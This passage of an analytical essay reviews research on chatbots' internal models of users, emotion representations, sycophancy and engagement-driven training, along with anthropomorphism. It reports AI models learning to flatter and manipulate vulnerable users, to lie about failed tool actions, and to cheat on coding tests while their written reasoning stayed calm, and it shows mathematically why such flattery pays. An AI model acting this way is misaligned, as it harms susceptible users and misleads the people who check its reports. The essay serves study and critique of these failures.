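Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same four attributes without looking inside the model. He trained classifiers on counts of short sequences in the conversation text, and they reached accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98. All the probe accuracies that Chen's team had reported for reading attributes fell within the margin of error.

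Garg suggests judging a probe by how much it adds to what simple features of the text can already predict. He calls that level the floor, and the best possible prediction from the full input the ceiling:

share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Comparing a probe with a text classifier can also support the probe. In another study he re-examined, researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers also worked on statements about Spanish translations, with an accuracy of 0.97. A classifier trained on the wording of the number statements scored 0.49 on the translations, which is about chance. The probe therefore achieved (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94 per cent, of the possible improvement over the classifier. For the attributes of Chen's users, the text classifier left hardly any room for improvement.

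So the accuracies don't show whether Llama-2 had a user model. If someone writes "as a grandmother of six", a word counter and a perceptive listener will both get her sex and rough age right, but that doesn't mean the listener was only counting words. Garg makes the same point. He also found that the word counter's score fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when he trained it on conversations written by one model and tested it on conversations written by another. A probe that stayed accurate in the same test would be much better evidence of a user model.

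In the steering experiments, changing the model's internal activity changed what the chatbot wrote, which word counts can't explain. But pushing the activity towards "woman" may work much as adding the word "woman" to the transcript would, by making certain other words more likely. The experiments show what the model would do if its activity were different, but not that it normally reaches that activity by inferring something about the user. To show that, researchers need cases where the user never states the attribute, and they need to check that the model's replies depend on what it inferred.

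### Guesses from a name or a job

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) tested four open models in this way. They trained probes on messages in which users stated their gender, race and class outright. Each message also described somebody else, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so the probes had to distinguish the user from other people. They then applied the same probes to users who had given only a name, a job or a taste in sport.

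For Magistral, a French model, the gender probe ranked a typical woman's first name above a typical man's about 99 per cent of the time. In Qwen, a Chinese model, the probe's gender score for a user's job correlated at 0.87 with the share of US workers in that job who are women. This is harder to attribute to wording than Chen's result, because a word counter trained on "I'm a woman" could not infer gender from "I'm a nurse". Steering along the gender direction also changed which first names the models guessed for a user.

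Most of what these probes found is stereotype. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti searched the training text of OLMo, one of the four models, and found that the gender OLMo associated with each job closely matched the share of women among the people the text described doing that job. If Ruth says that she works in advertising, a model like this will represent her partly as a typical person in advertising. People make similar assumptions about strangers, and these assumptions are useful on average, but they aren't knowledge about Ruth herself.

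Cues about a user's gender can affect the advice a model gives. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, refused more than 98 per cent of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. But when a stored profile listed sports associated with men, it recommended the stereotypically male job in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent when the sports were associated with women. Outsiders can't inspect GPT-5's internal activity, so this finding is only about its behaviour. All the prompts were synthetic, and the categories were crude (male or female, Black or white, rich or poor).

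Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, studied the assumptions about a user that a model's answers reflect, whether or not those assumptions are correct. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, they call these revealed beliefs. If a user has mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model that gives the rate for the euro has treated her as someone living in France or nearby. The researchers asked follow-up questions of this sort and used another model to judge which assumptions each answer reflected. They then trained a decoder, which is a copy of the language model that takes the original model's activity as input and answers questions about it in English, such as which nationality the model has assumed for the user.

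On real conversations, the decoder for a small Llama model identified the user's gender correctly 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for asking the model directly. Both figures are poor, since always guessing one gender would be right about half the time. The decoder matched the model's own assumption more often, in 73 per cent of cases, so it was picking up the model's guesses, including mistaken ones. Some may not have been guesses about the user at all. When users asked the Llama models to write a story about them, the main character was almost always female, regardless of the user's gender.

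Transluce's steering tests show why we need separate evidence that a model uses the information a decoder can read from it. A decoder that looked at a single middle layer read user attributes about as well as one that looked at every layer. The researchers then adjusted the model's activity until each decoder gave a different answer, such as "male" instead of "female". The model's replies changed to match when they used the every-layer decoder, but mostly stayed the same when they used the single-layer one.

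There is also evidence from everyday chatbot use. MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study that collected two weeks of conversations from each participant and tested how five models responded with that history available. Four of the five became more agreeable, and a condensed profile of the user in the model's memory had the largest effect. When explaining politics, however, the models did not echo a user's views more unless they could infer those views accurately from the conversation. This is what one would expect if their replies depended on inferences about the particular user.

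### Representations of emotion

Ruth felt understood because she felt that the chatbot had noticed her emotions, not her gender or nationality. The most detailed study of that kind of information is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 words for emotions and had the model write twelve short stories for each emotion on each of a hundred topics, about 205,000 stories in all. Each story had to convey the emotion through what the character did, said and thought, without using the word or a close synonym.

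The researchers fed the stories back through the model and averaged its activity over the stories for each emotion. They subtracted the average across all emotions from each result, then removed patterns that also varied in neutral text. This left a direction in the activity for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

To check that the vectors tracked more than emotional vocabulary, the researchers changed one digit in a user's message. The user writes that she feels great, has just taken 1,000 mg of Tylenol (paracetamol) and has no more pain, and asks for help getting more. In the other version the dose is 8,000 mg, which can kill. Both messages are cheerful, but the "terrified" vector was more active in the model's later layers with the higher dose. To produce that difference, the model has to combine the number with the name of the drug and the fact that the user has already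 taken it. This is a better test than a condolence because the emotional words in the message are at odds with the danger it describes.

The model also represents different people's emotions separately. Its activity for the current speaker's feelings lies in a nearly unrelated direction to its activity for the other party's. When a text says that one friend is calm and another is upset, and later refers back to one of them, the representation of that friend's emotion becomes active again. A model with this ability could represent Ruth's grief separately from her colleagues' belief that she is over it.

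The "loving" vector is the most relevant to warmth. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account for general readers, gives the example of a user who writes "Everything is just terrible right now." The vector becomes active just before the reply and stays active during it. The researchers also tested eight messages in which the user's mood differed from the expected tone of the reply. In all eight, "loving" rose between the end of the user's message and the marker that opens the chatbot's turn. Across the emotions, activity at that marker predicted the reply's emotional tone better than activity at the end of the user's message did (a correlation of 0.87 against 0.59).

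So the representation seems to be part of how the model prepares a kind answer. It is weaker evidence about whether the model has registered this user's sadness, because "loving" also rose for others of the eight messages, including a complaint about a quarterly sales report and a remark that archaeologists had found edible honey in Egyptian tombs.

Steering showed that the emotion vectors affect what the model writes. When the researchers strengthened "loving", "happy" or "calm", the model became more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy. Weakening these vectors made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user says that her paintings predict the future and that she is now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed that she seal a dated painting and see what happened. With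 "loving" weakened, it gave roughly the same answer with less tact. With "loving" strengthened, it told her, "Your art connects past, present and future in ways beyond understanding." This was the worst of the three replies, but she might well have felt most understood by it.

The model's writing also may not reflect its internal activity. In programming tasks that had no honest solution, strengthening the model's representation of "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from about 5 per cent at the lowest setting to about 70 per cent at the highest. In some of those cases, its written reasoning stayed calm.

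Post-training changes which emotions become active. The researchers gave the model a message from a user who had stopped talking to most people because the chatbot was the first presence that "really listens". Before post-training, the model said it was honoured by the user's trust and gently raised a concern. After post-training, it said outright that it was worried about the user's isolation. "Loving" was highly active in both versions, but post-training made "elated" less active and "weary" and "gloomy" more active.

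### Why the emotion study does not show feeling

The researchers describe "functional emotions" in Claude, meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on people's emotions and driven by representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim to have found feelings. The same vectors become active whether a concept applies to the chatbot, the user or a character in a story. Similarly, a novelist needs a working idea of jealousy to write a jealous husband, but need not be jealous while writing. The model learned these concepts from human writing, and it has no heart rate or stress hormones for them to affect.

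The researchers also found nothing in the model like a lasting human mood. They trained another classifier to detect what a character was feeling even when the conversation was about something else. It identified hidden emotions 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training data. The vectors the researchers could validate represent whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. If Claude sounds sad for an hour, that may be because the model keeps drawing on the same sad transcript.

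These findings don't prove that Claude feels nothing, because the study wasn't designed to detect experience. The researchers' methods could have missed a lasting state, and nobody knows whether a feeling has to last in that way. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the study on Claude because the company doesn't release the model. But several earlier studies, including work on open models, had found similar representations of emotion, so the evidence for the basic finding doesn't come only from Anthropic.

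### Tests of reasoning about other minds

Examining a model's internals shows what information it has. To test whether someone can reason with such information, psychologists have traditionally used short stories about who believes what. Language models now do very well on these tests, but they have sometimes passed the standard version and failed when researchers made a small change. The stories also resemble many in the training text.

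*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games instead. In one, the player is an employee who can work or shirk, and the opponent is an employer who can inspect or not. The opponent is a program that adapts to what the player seems to expect, so a player does best by anticipating what it will predict. GPT-5 scored about as well as people over 150 rounds. Several older models did much worse, and one from DeepSeek shirked in nearly 99 per cent of rounds.

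The researchers also told some models to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. All of these models improved, including DeepSeek's, whose predictions were no better than chance. DeepSeek's model seems to have gained by varying its moves, so a higher score in this game doesn't always mean better reasoning about the opponent.

In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 beat the human average against all three opponents. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. People had three seconds for each move, and GPT-5 had no such limit. Still, this result from a model now more than a year old is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only repeat phrases about other minds. It shows skill at predicting behaviour, but the opponents were programs with no feelings to understand, and someone can be very good at rock-paper-scissors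 and very bad at comforting a grieving person.

In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave language models standard tests of cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing it). On a test of which emotion a situation would cause, GPT-4o scored 0.80 and psychology students averaged 0.71. GPT-4o and two other models also got perfect marks on a set of stories about white lies, bluffs and misunderstandings. The best human group they were compared with on those stories was a class of eight-year-olds, so outscoring the humans is less impressive than it sounds.

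The models did far worse on affective empathy, where GPT-4o scored 14 and students scored about 44. But the test was a questionnaire in which people rate their own emotional reactions to others. Developers often train chatbots to say that they have no feelings, and a chatbot that says so will get a low score whatever is going on inside it. A companion app trained to say that it shares its users' pain would presumably score very well. A model's score on this test, whether low or high, is therefore not evidence of whether it has affective empathy.

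### What probably lies behind the reply to Ruth

A current model very likely represents much of what Ruth wrote, including that she is grieving, that she hides it at work, and that her colleagues have misread her. The research on emotions shows that models track different people's feelings and combine facts that no single word contains. The model probably also represents estimates of her sex, age and class, but these rely heavily on stereotypes and may be wrong.

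There is good evidence that models use some of what they represent about a user. Changing the representation of an emotion changes the reply, and so does changing the representation of a user's gender in the open models researchers have tested. It is less clear how much of an ordinary reply depends on the particular user. The reply "I'm here, and you don't have to pretend with me" draws on Ruth's word "pretending", but its warmth might have been much the same for anybody.

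Nobody has shown that a model keeps a lasting, unified picture of Ruth or feels anything about her. Critics are wrong to say that nothing lies behind the reply, because the model has to represent quite a lot to write it. But this research doesn't support users who take the reply as a sign that the chatbot cares about them, since the closest thing to care that anyone has found inside a model also becomes active before a reply about honey.

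## Whose goals does a chatbot's side of the conversation serve?

The chatbot's question "What was she like?" may serve Ruth's goals, those of the company behind the chatbot, or both. Critics often say that a chatbot has "its own goals" in a conversation, but they use the phrase to mean at least four things, which require different evidence.

| What "its own goals" can mean | Example | Evidence that would show it |
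|---|---|---|
| What training rewards | Replies that end with a question score higher | The training data and scoring rule, or a change in behaviour when developers change the scoring |
| What the operator's hidden instructions ask for | "Find out more about the user's family" | The text of the instructions |
| What the company earns from | Subscriptions that lapse when people stop chatting | Accounts, prices, and the figures managers use to judge a new version |
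| What the character in the chat says it wants | "I want to hear all about her" | A transcript shows only that the character said it; a real want should also affect what the model does when nobody has told it to play that character |

The operator is the company that runs the chatbot, which may not be the company that trained the model. The operator's business goals, the goal the model was trained toward, the instructions it is given, and the wishes its character expresses can conflict. For example, a company might earn money from renewed subscriptions, train its model on raters' approval, and instruct it to suggest a break after an hour, while the character tells a user that it never wants her to leave.

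### The training objectives

In the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text, the aim is to make this number, called the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "My mother died in March" and the model gave "March" a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss, whereas a probability of 0.5 would add only 0.7. The formula has no term for a reader, so this stage favours text that would please Ruth or keep her talking only where a person would probably have written such text.

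Post-training rewards whole replies instead. In its standard form, the aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the conversation so far, y is the reply, and r(x, y) is the reward, a number that scores the reply. E means the average over many conversations and replies. The other term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. KL is zero when the two give every reply the same probability, and it grows as π comes to favour replies that π₀ would rarely have written. β sets how much drift counts against the model. Without this penalty, training often ends up with strange text that happens to score well.

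If the scores come from people who compare two replies, developers usually train a separate reward model to predict their choices. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for its social chatbots. The reward model gives the two replies scores r₁ and r₂, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). If one reply scores one point higher than the other, raters should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time.

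Developers rarely reward a chatbot for approval alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company also considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and that the weight it gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

### Why approval can favour seeming to understand

An approval rating measures how a reply strikes the person reading it. If Ruth asks for a spreadsheet formula, she can test it, so the chatbot earns her approval mainly by being right. But suppose she writes that nobody at work has mentioned her mother since April. The chatbot could reply that her colleagues are cold people who never cared about her, or that the silence must hurt and some of them may be afraid of upsetting her. The second guess may well be more accurate, but Ruth can't check it, and the first may make her feel more understood that evening. If she rates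 the reply on the spot, a model can score well without being accurate about what her colleagues think.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for models optimised for users' well-being, argues that when ratings reward affirmation, models learn to confuse supporting someone's feelings with endorsing their beliefs.

Approval also rewards real understanding, since a chatbot that works out why Ruth left the restaurant on Mother's Day will usually please her more than one that doesn't. So it matters how often raters prefer flattery to accuracy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, studied this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three large collections of people's choices between replies. They used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In a check on 299 examples, the model's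 grades matched the majority of human judges 92 per cent of the time.

The overall preference for agreement was weak. In the collection where it was strongest, people chose the more agreeable reply 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent of the time, and the rest were ties. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the results varied widely between collections. The more agreeable reply was ahead by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, but behind by 2 points in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries. Some groups of raters, though not people in general, therefore reward flattery in the kind of conversation Ruth is having.

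When developers use language models instead of human raters, they give the models written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with criteria that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with criteria that played those values down. The researchers had chosen these values because they expected them to encourage flattery. Values chosen at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

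### A small minority can change what pays

Average preferences can hide what training does to a few people. In an invented example, a chatbot can answer either honestly or with flattery, and its reward is whether the user approves. Everyone approves of honest replies 70 per cent of the time. Flattery gets approval 60 per cent of the time from 98 per cent of users, and 95 per cent of the time from the other 2 per cent. The average scores are:

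- honesty for everyone: 0.700
- flattery for everyone: 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.607
- flattery for the 2 per cent and honesty for the rest: 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.705

A model gets the highest score under this reward by flattering the people most susceptible to flattery and being honest with everyone else. A developer who compared only a model that is honest with everyone and a model that flatters everyone would miss this and think that the reward encouraged honesty.

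The model doesn't have to identify susceptible users with certainty. Flattery gains 0.25 with a susceptible user and loses 0.10 with anyone else, so its expected gain is positive whenever the chance that the user is susceptible exceeds 0.10 / 0.35, or about 29 per cent. Models that can predict someone's gender from their job may well be able to make a prediction this rough.

The drift penalty does not cancel the small overall improvement from 0.700 to 0.705, because the gain is larger in the conversations where it occurs. The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that the starting model flatters in 1 per cent of replies and β is 0.05. Flattery then rises to about 60 per cent of replies with users whom the model can recognise as susceptible, and falls to about one reply in 700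 with everyone else. Being rare does not protect susceptible users, because their number doesn't enter the calculation.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same idealised kind of post-training on people's ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It traces sycophancy to people's preferences, which training then amplifies. On this account, even a perfectly accurate reward model would not remove the problem, because it would predict that some people like flattery. Real training only approximates this ideal and may never find the best policy.

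### Models that learned whom to flatter

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would produce a policy like this. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, most of them played by the same kind of model. In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Most of these users approved of sound advice. The rest, whose descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged them to give in.

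Even when only 2 per cent of users were of this kind, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It gave different answers to two users who differed only in these traits. The researchers got similar results when the descriptions did not say that anyone was gullible, so the model could learn to use other cues.

Attempts to fix the problem sometimes made it harder to see. In another test, a chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In the therapy conversations, adding standard safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on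 public safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

The researchers instructed some simulated users to approve of harmful advice, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. It shows that a model can learn through training to find such people if they exist and it can recognise them.

Later work supports parts of this result. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at inferring a user's biases. OpenAI and Meta have found that approval from real users can favour flattery. Neither company has reported that a released chatbot singled out vulnerable people, but the averages companies usually publish would probably not reveal it.

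### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

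OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed memory and the data it used. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributed the sycophancy to a focus on short-term feedback and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

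Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but people in a small trial liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went by the trial results. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it was risky to use thumbs-up data at all.

This is fairly good evidence of what the training rewarded, because OpenAI had little reason to invent a fault in its own product. It is much weaker evidence that the company wanted flattery. OpenAI's published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy, and it withdrew the update within days. But it also released the model because users liked it, and its trials measured both how people rated the chatbot and how much they used it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions,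 found that many users thought the flattery was a deliberate business decision to keep them engaged. They may be right about some products, but their suspicion doesn't show what OpenAI intended.

### Companions trained to bring people back

Some companies have said openly that they select replies for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion app Chai did this. The researchers trained a reward model on past conversations to predict whether a user would keep chatting after a given reply. The chatbot, a language model fine-tuned on novels, then wrote several possible replies to each message, usually four, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one.

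The researchers compared different versions of the reward model in a month-long trial with new users. One version predicted whether the user would continue, and another whether she would accept the reply without asking for a different one. Their effects were quite different:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
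| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues say that companies will often try to optimise retention, the share of users who come back. A company that wants people to come back next month should not simply make each conversation as long as possible, so critics who say that chatbots "maximise engagement" should specify whether they mean retention or conversation length.

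Meta's work is more recent and larger in scale. Nie and colleagues describe fifteen versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and state that their goal was to improve engagement. They trained the model mainly on annotators' judgements of which of two replies was more engaging. In week-long trials with real users, seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 per cent in how much they used them.

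The one failure, version 12, shows how a training reward can diverge from what the company wants. On conversations from real users, the reward model rated version 12's replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7 per cent of the time, a far better score than usual. But people used the new version 2.9 per cent less. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and from then on treated very high scores as a warning sign.

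Meta's researchers also found that ratings from users encouraged flattery. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up came to favour such pleasantries. Partly for this reason, the team did not directly reward the chatbot for replies that were predicted to get a thumbs-up or another message from the user. It did use both predictions to help choose which replies later versions would learn from.

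Neither paper shows that the companies profited from pretended understanding, since people also use a chatbot more when it is funnier or faster. At Chai, a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3 per cent, and Meta got part of its increase by adding pictures. But Meta reports measuring success by engagement, safety, how well the characters follow their descriptions, and checks on style and general ability. None of these measures whether people were less lonely or better off after using the characters.

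What earns a company money also depends on how it charges. If Ruth pays a flat monthly fee, every extra message uses computing time that the company has to pay for, so it may care more about whether she renews than about how long she talks. A company that sells advertising may earn more the longer she talks.

### "Day", a companion with hidden goals

An operator can also steer a conversation without retraining the model, by giving it instructions that the user never sees. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) examines how people experience this and how they react when they find out. The researchers recruited 22 adults, with an average age of 24, to talk to a companion called Day. On average, participants used it over 25.6 days and talked to it for 3.4 hours in total, about five times as long as the study required.

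The participants knew that Day was a chatbot designed to mimic a person, but not that the researchers had written two strategies for it. Under the depth-seeking strategy, Day stayed on a subject and kept probing, even if the participant tried to deflect it. Under the breadth-seeking strategy, it changed the subject readily and tried to learn new things about the participant. The researchers switched Day from depth to breadth on 22 July 2025 and back a month later, and 18 of the 22 participants talked to both versions.

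Before each session, a language model read the participant's whole history with Day and wrote a psychological profile, advice on how to approach the person, a list of shared memories, and several goals for the conversation. A second model used these notes to write Day's replies. One participant drank coffee every day but disliked it, and had called it "liquid responsibility". Day's goals for her included exploring what this ritual meant. For another participant, the goal was to understand the roots of their guilt.

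Half the participants said Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. One woman felt pushed by its constant questions, while a man thought it asked better follow-up questions than people do. Twelve participants acted on its suggestions, including one who went to a bookshop with his girlfriend.

Some participants took scripted behaviour as a sign of something more. When one man tried to end a topic, Day answered, "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now", and he felt it was no longer behaving like a tool. The researchers' instructions included a very similar line as an example of what to say to someone who seemed uninterested. They also told Day to say so when it was bored. Day said this to a woman who had mentioned a trauma, and she took it as a sign of resilience rather than a dismissal.

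The instructions went further than most companion apps' slogans, requiring Day to deny being an AI and claim a body that could eat, sleep and feel pain. This often put people off, and five participants objected when it said it had done something physical, such as making coffee.

At the end of the study, each participant had an interview of about 40 minutes. They looked through their own conversations, then extracts from other people's, before the researchers showed them the profile, advice, memories and goals. All 22 saw their conversations differently afterwards, but their reactions varied. One man had had no idea that Day would have conversational goals. A woman now thought Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Another woman said it didn't matter, because nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to vacuum. One man was glad that the design had made Day livelier, but he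 would have preferred not to know about it, because he would now keep looking for hooks.

Eleven participants reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to learn something about them. One had believed that it noticed their wish not to go deeper, but the breadth-seeking version did not go deep with anyone. Sixteen participants still thought that Day had adapted to them, and there was some basis for this, since its notes were about them. Twelve wanted a way to set limits, such as telling it not to dig so deep on days when they were tired.

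The study was small, and its participants were mostly young, educated people who knew that researchers might read what they wrote. All of them used a chatbot with a strategy, so the study had no ordinary chatbot for comparison. The researchers wrote the strategies, and a model following their instructions produced the goals. The study therefore shows that people can talk to a chatbot for weeks without discovering the goals in its instructions, but not that commercial companions have similar goals or that a model would develop them by itself.

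Notes like Day's may also make a chatbot less honest. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before her message, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Past conversations full of personal details also increased such agreement, even when they were somebody else's, so the models were not simply telling each user what she wanted to hear.

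Day's case also suggests caution about what a character says it wants. Day seemed eager to understand people's feelings until 22 July, and then it seemed eager to talk about something new. Both wishes came from its instructions, and the wish changed when the researchers changed those instructions. When Ruth's chatbot says it wants to hear about her mother, she cannot tell from that statement whether a similar edit would remove the wish.

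### Can a program that wants nothing have a goal?

A process can select replies for their effect on the user even if nothing in the process wants that effect. The critics' claim about goals can therefore hold even if defenders of chatbots are right, as they may well be, that a text predictor wants nothing and that it makes no difference to the model whether Ruth ever writes again.

In Chai's app, for example, the language model that wrote the replies stayed the same throughout and had no information about retention. But a user saw one of its replies rather than another partly because of the reply's expected effect on her. Post-training does much the same thing to the model itself, by making the kinds of reply that scored well more likely. Manipulation can arise this way without anyone intending it. Williams and colleagues attribute the manipulation in their experiment to imperfect feedback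 and expect other training methods to produce it too.

Williams and colleagues also let their model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning sometimes included a plan to manipulate the user, nearly always with the excuse that this was for the user's own good. This might be evidence of something like intent, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

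The argument from selection also has limits, because an effect is not always a goal. Rain can keep Ruth at home without having that as a goal. To show that longer conversations are a goal of the question "What was she like?", a critic needs evidence that the chatbot asks it partly because similar questions kept earlier users talking or won their approval. The critic could test this by training the same model without rewarding it for longer conversations or user approval, then checking whether it asks such questions less often. Ruth can't find this out from her transcript, since a good friend might have asked the same thing.

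A company is still responsible for an effect that nobody planned, because once it knows that a measure rewards flattery, it has to decide whether to keep using that measure. OpenAI withdrew its update, and Meta's team did not train directly on predicted thumbs-up.

Ruth may share the company's goal. If she enjoys the conversations and they help her, both may want them to continue. But her view may change as she uses the chatbot. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for training models on what each individual wants, but concedes that such a system might gradually shift people's preferences towards its own objectives. The paper calls this "preference laundering". If that happened to Ruth, she could sincerely say that the chatbot gave her what she wanted, so it would be more useful to know what she wanted before she started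 and whether she still sees her sister.

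## Why do people feel understood by a program, and who finds it familiar?

Ruth feels understood partly because people tend to treat complicated things as if they had minds, and partly because telling someone something painful and getting a good answer ordinarily makes people feel understood. A company may profit from that feeling, but the profit doesn't explain it. Both causes affect some people more than others, and some people's histories seem to make chatbots more appealing to them.

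### Treating a program as if it had a mind

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we rely on what it is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time on its dial. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. People take this stance when they play chess against a computer. They can't calculate what its circuits will do, but they can safely predict that it will try to save its queen.

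Ruth can do the same. If she assumes that her chatbot wants to comfort her and believes her mother is dead, she will expect it not to suggest a Mother's Day brunch, and she will probably be right. She could never make that prediction from the billions of numbers inside the model. The intentional stance is a sensible strategy here, and she can use it without being deluded.

Dennett thought that if the strategy reliably works on something, that thing really has beliefs, because there is nothing more to having them. Many philosophers disagree. But even on his view, the strategy justifies attributing only those beliefs and wants that help us predict behaviour. We can predict the chatbot's replies quite well by assuming that it wants to comfort Ruth. Assuming that it misses her while she is at work doesn't help us predict anything, because it does nothing during those hours except send any notifications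 the company has scheduled.

People attribute intentions even to very simple things. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall a classic animation of moving triangles and circles in which viewers saw pursuit, fear and escape. Natural selection may have favoured people who saw agents too often, because failing to notice a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a bush for one does little harm. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Freire and colleagues call the equivalent reaction to text "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They suggest that coherent, emotional writing gives an impression of a mind, which may persist even when readers know a computer produced the text. They add that such impressions are not always wrong.

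In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of why people anthropomorphise more at some times than at others. The first factor is that people know more about people than about anything else, so they fall back on this knowledge when something resembles a person and they have no better way to understand it. The second is the wish to predict and control things, which makes people more inclined to see a mind in something that behaves erratically. The third is the wish for company.

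Later experiments gave the theory some support. People whose computers often malfunctioned were more likely to say that the machines seemed to have minds of their own. Lonelier people described gadgets in more human terms, including an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner, though that study was very small. All three factors apply to Ruth. Her chatbot writes as a person would, she can't tell why it produced those words, and her mother has died. The theory implies that she would see less of a mind in the chatbot if she learned how language models work. But she might still feel understood, because a reply can fit her situation whatever she thinks wrote it.

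### Are people polite to computers?

In the 1990s, Stanford communication researchers Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers. Their participants knew that computers were machines and agreed that nobody should treat them as people, but seemed to treat them that way anyway. If this theory, known as "computers are social actors", is right, Ruth can respond to a chatbot as she would to a friend without holding any false belief about it.

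*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the theory's best-known experiment, a 1994 study of politeness toward computers. Each participant learned 20 facts about American culture from a computer and then took a test on it. The computer told everyone that they had got eight of the twelve questions right, and praised its own teaching. Some participants then rated its performance on the same computer, and others on an identical one in the next room. The average rating was 5.6 out of 10 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. People usually judge someone more kindly to their face than behind their back, and the participants appeared to treat the computer the same way.

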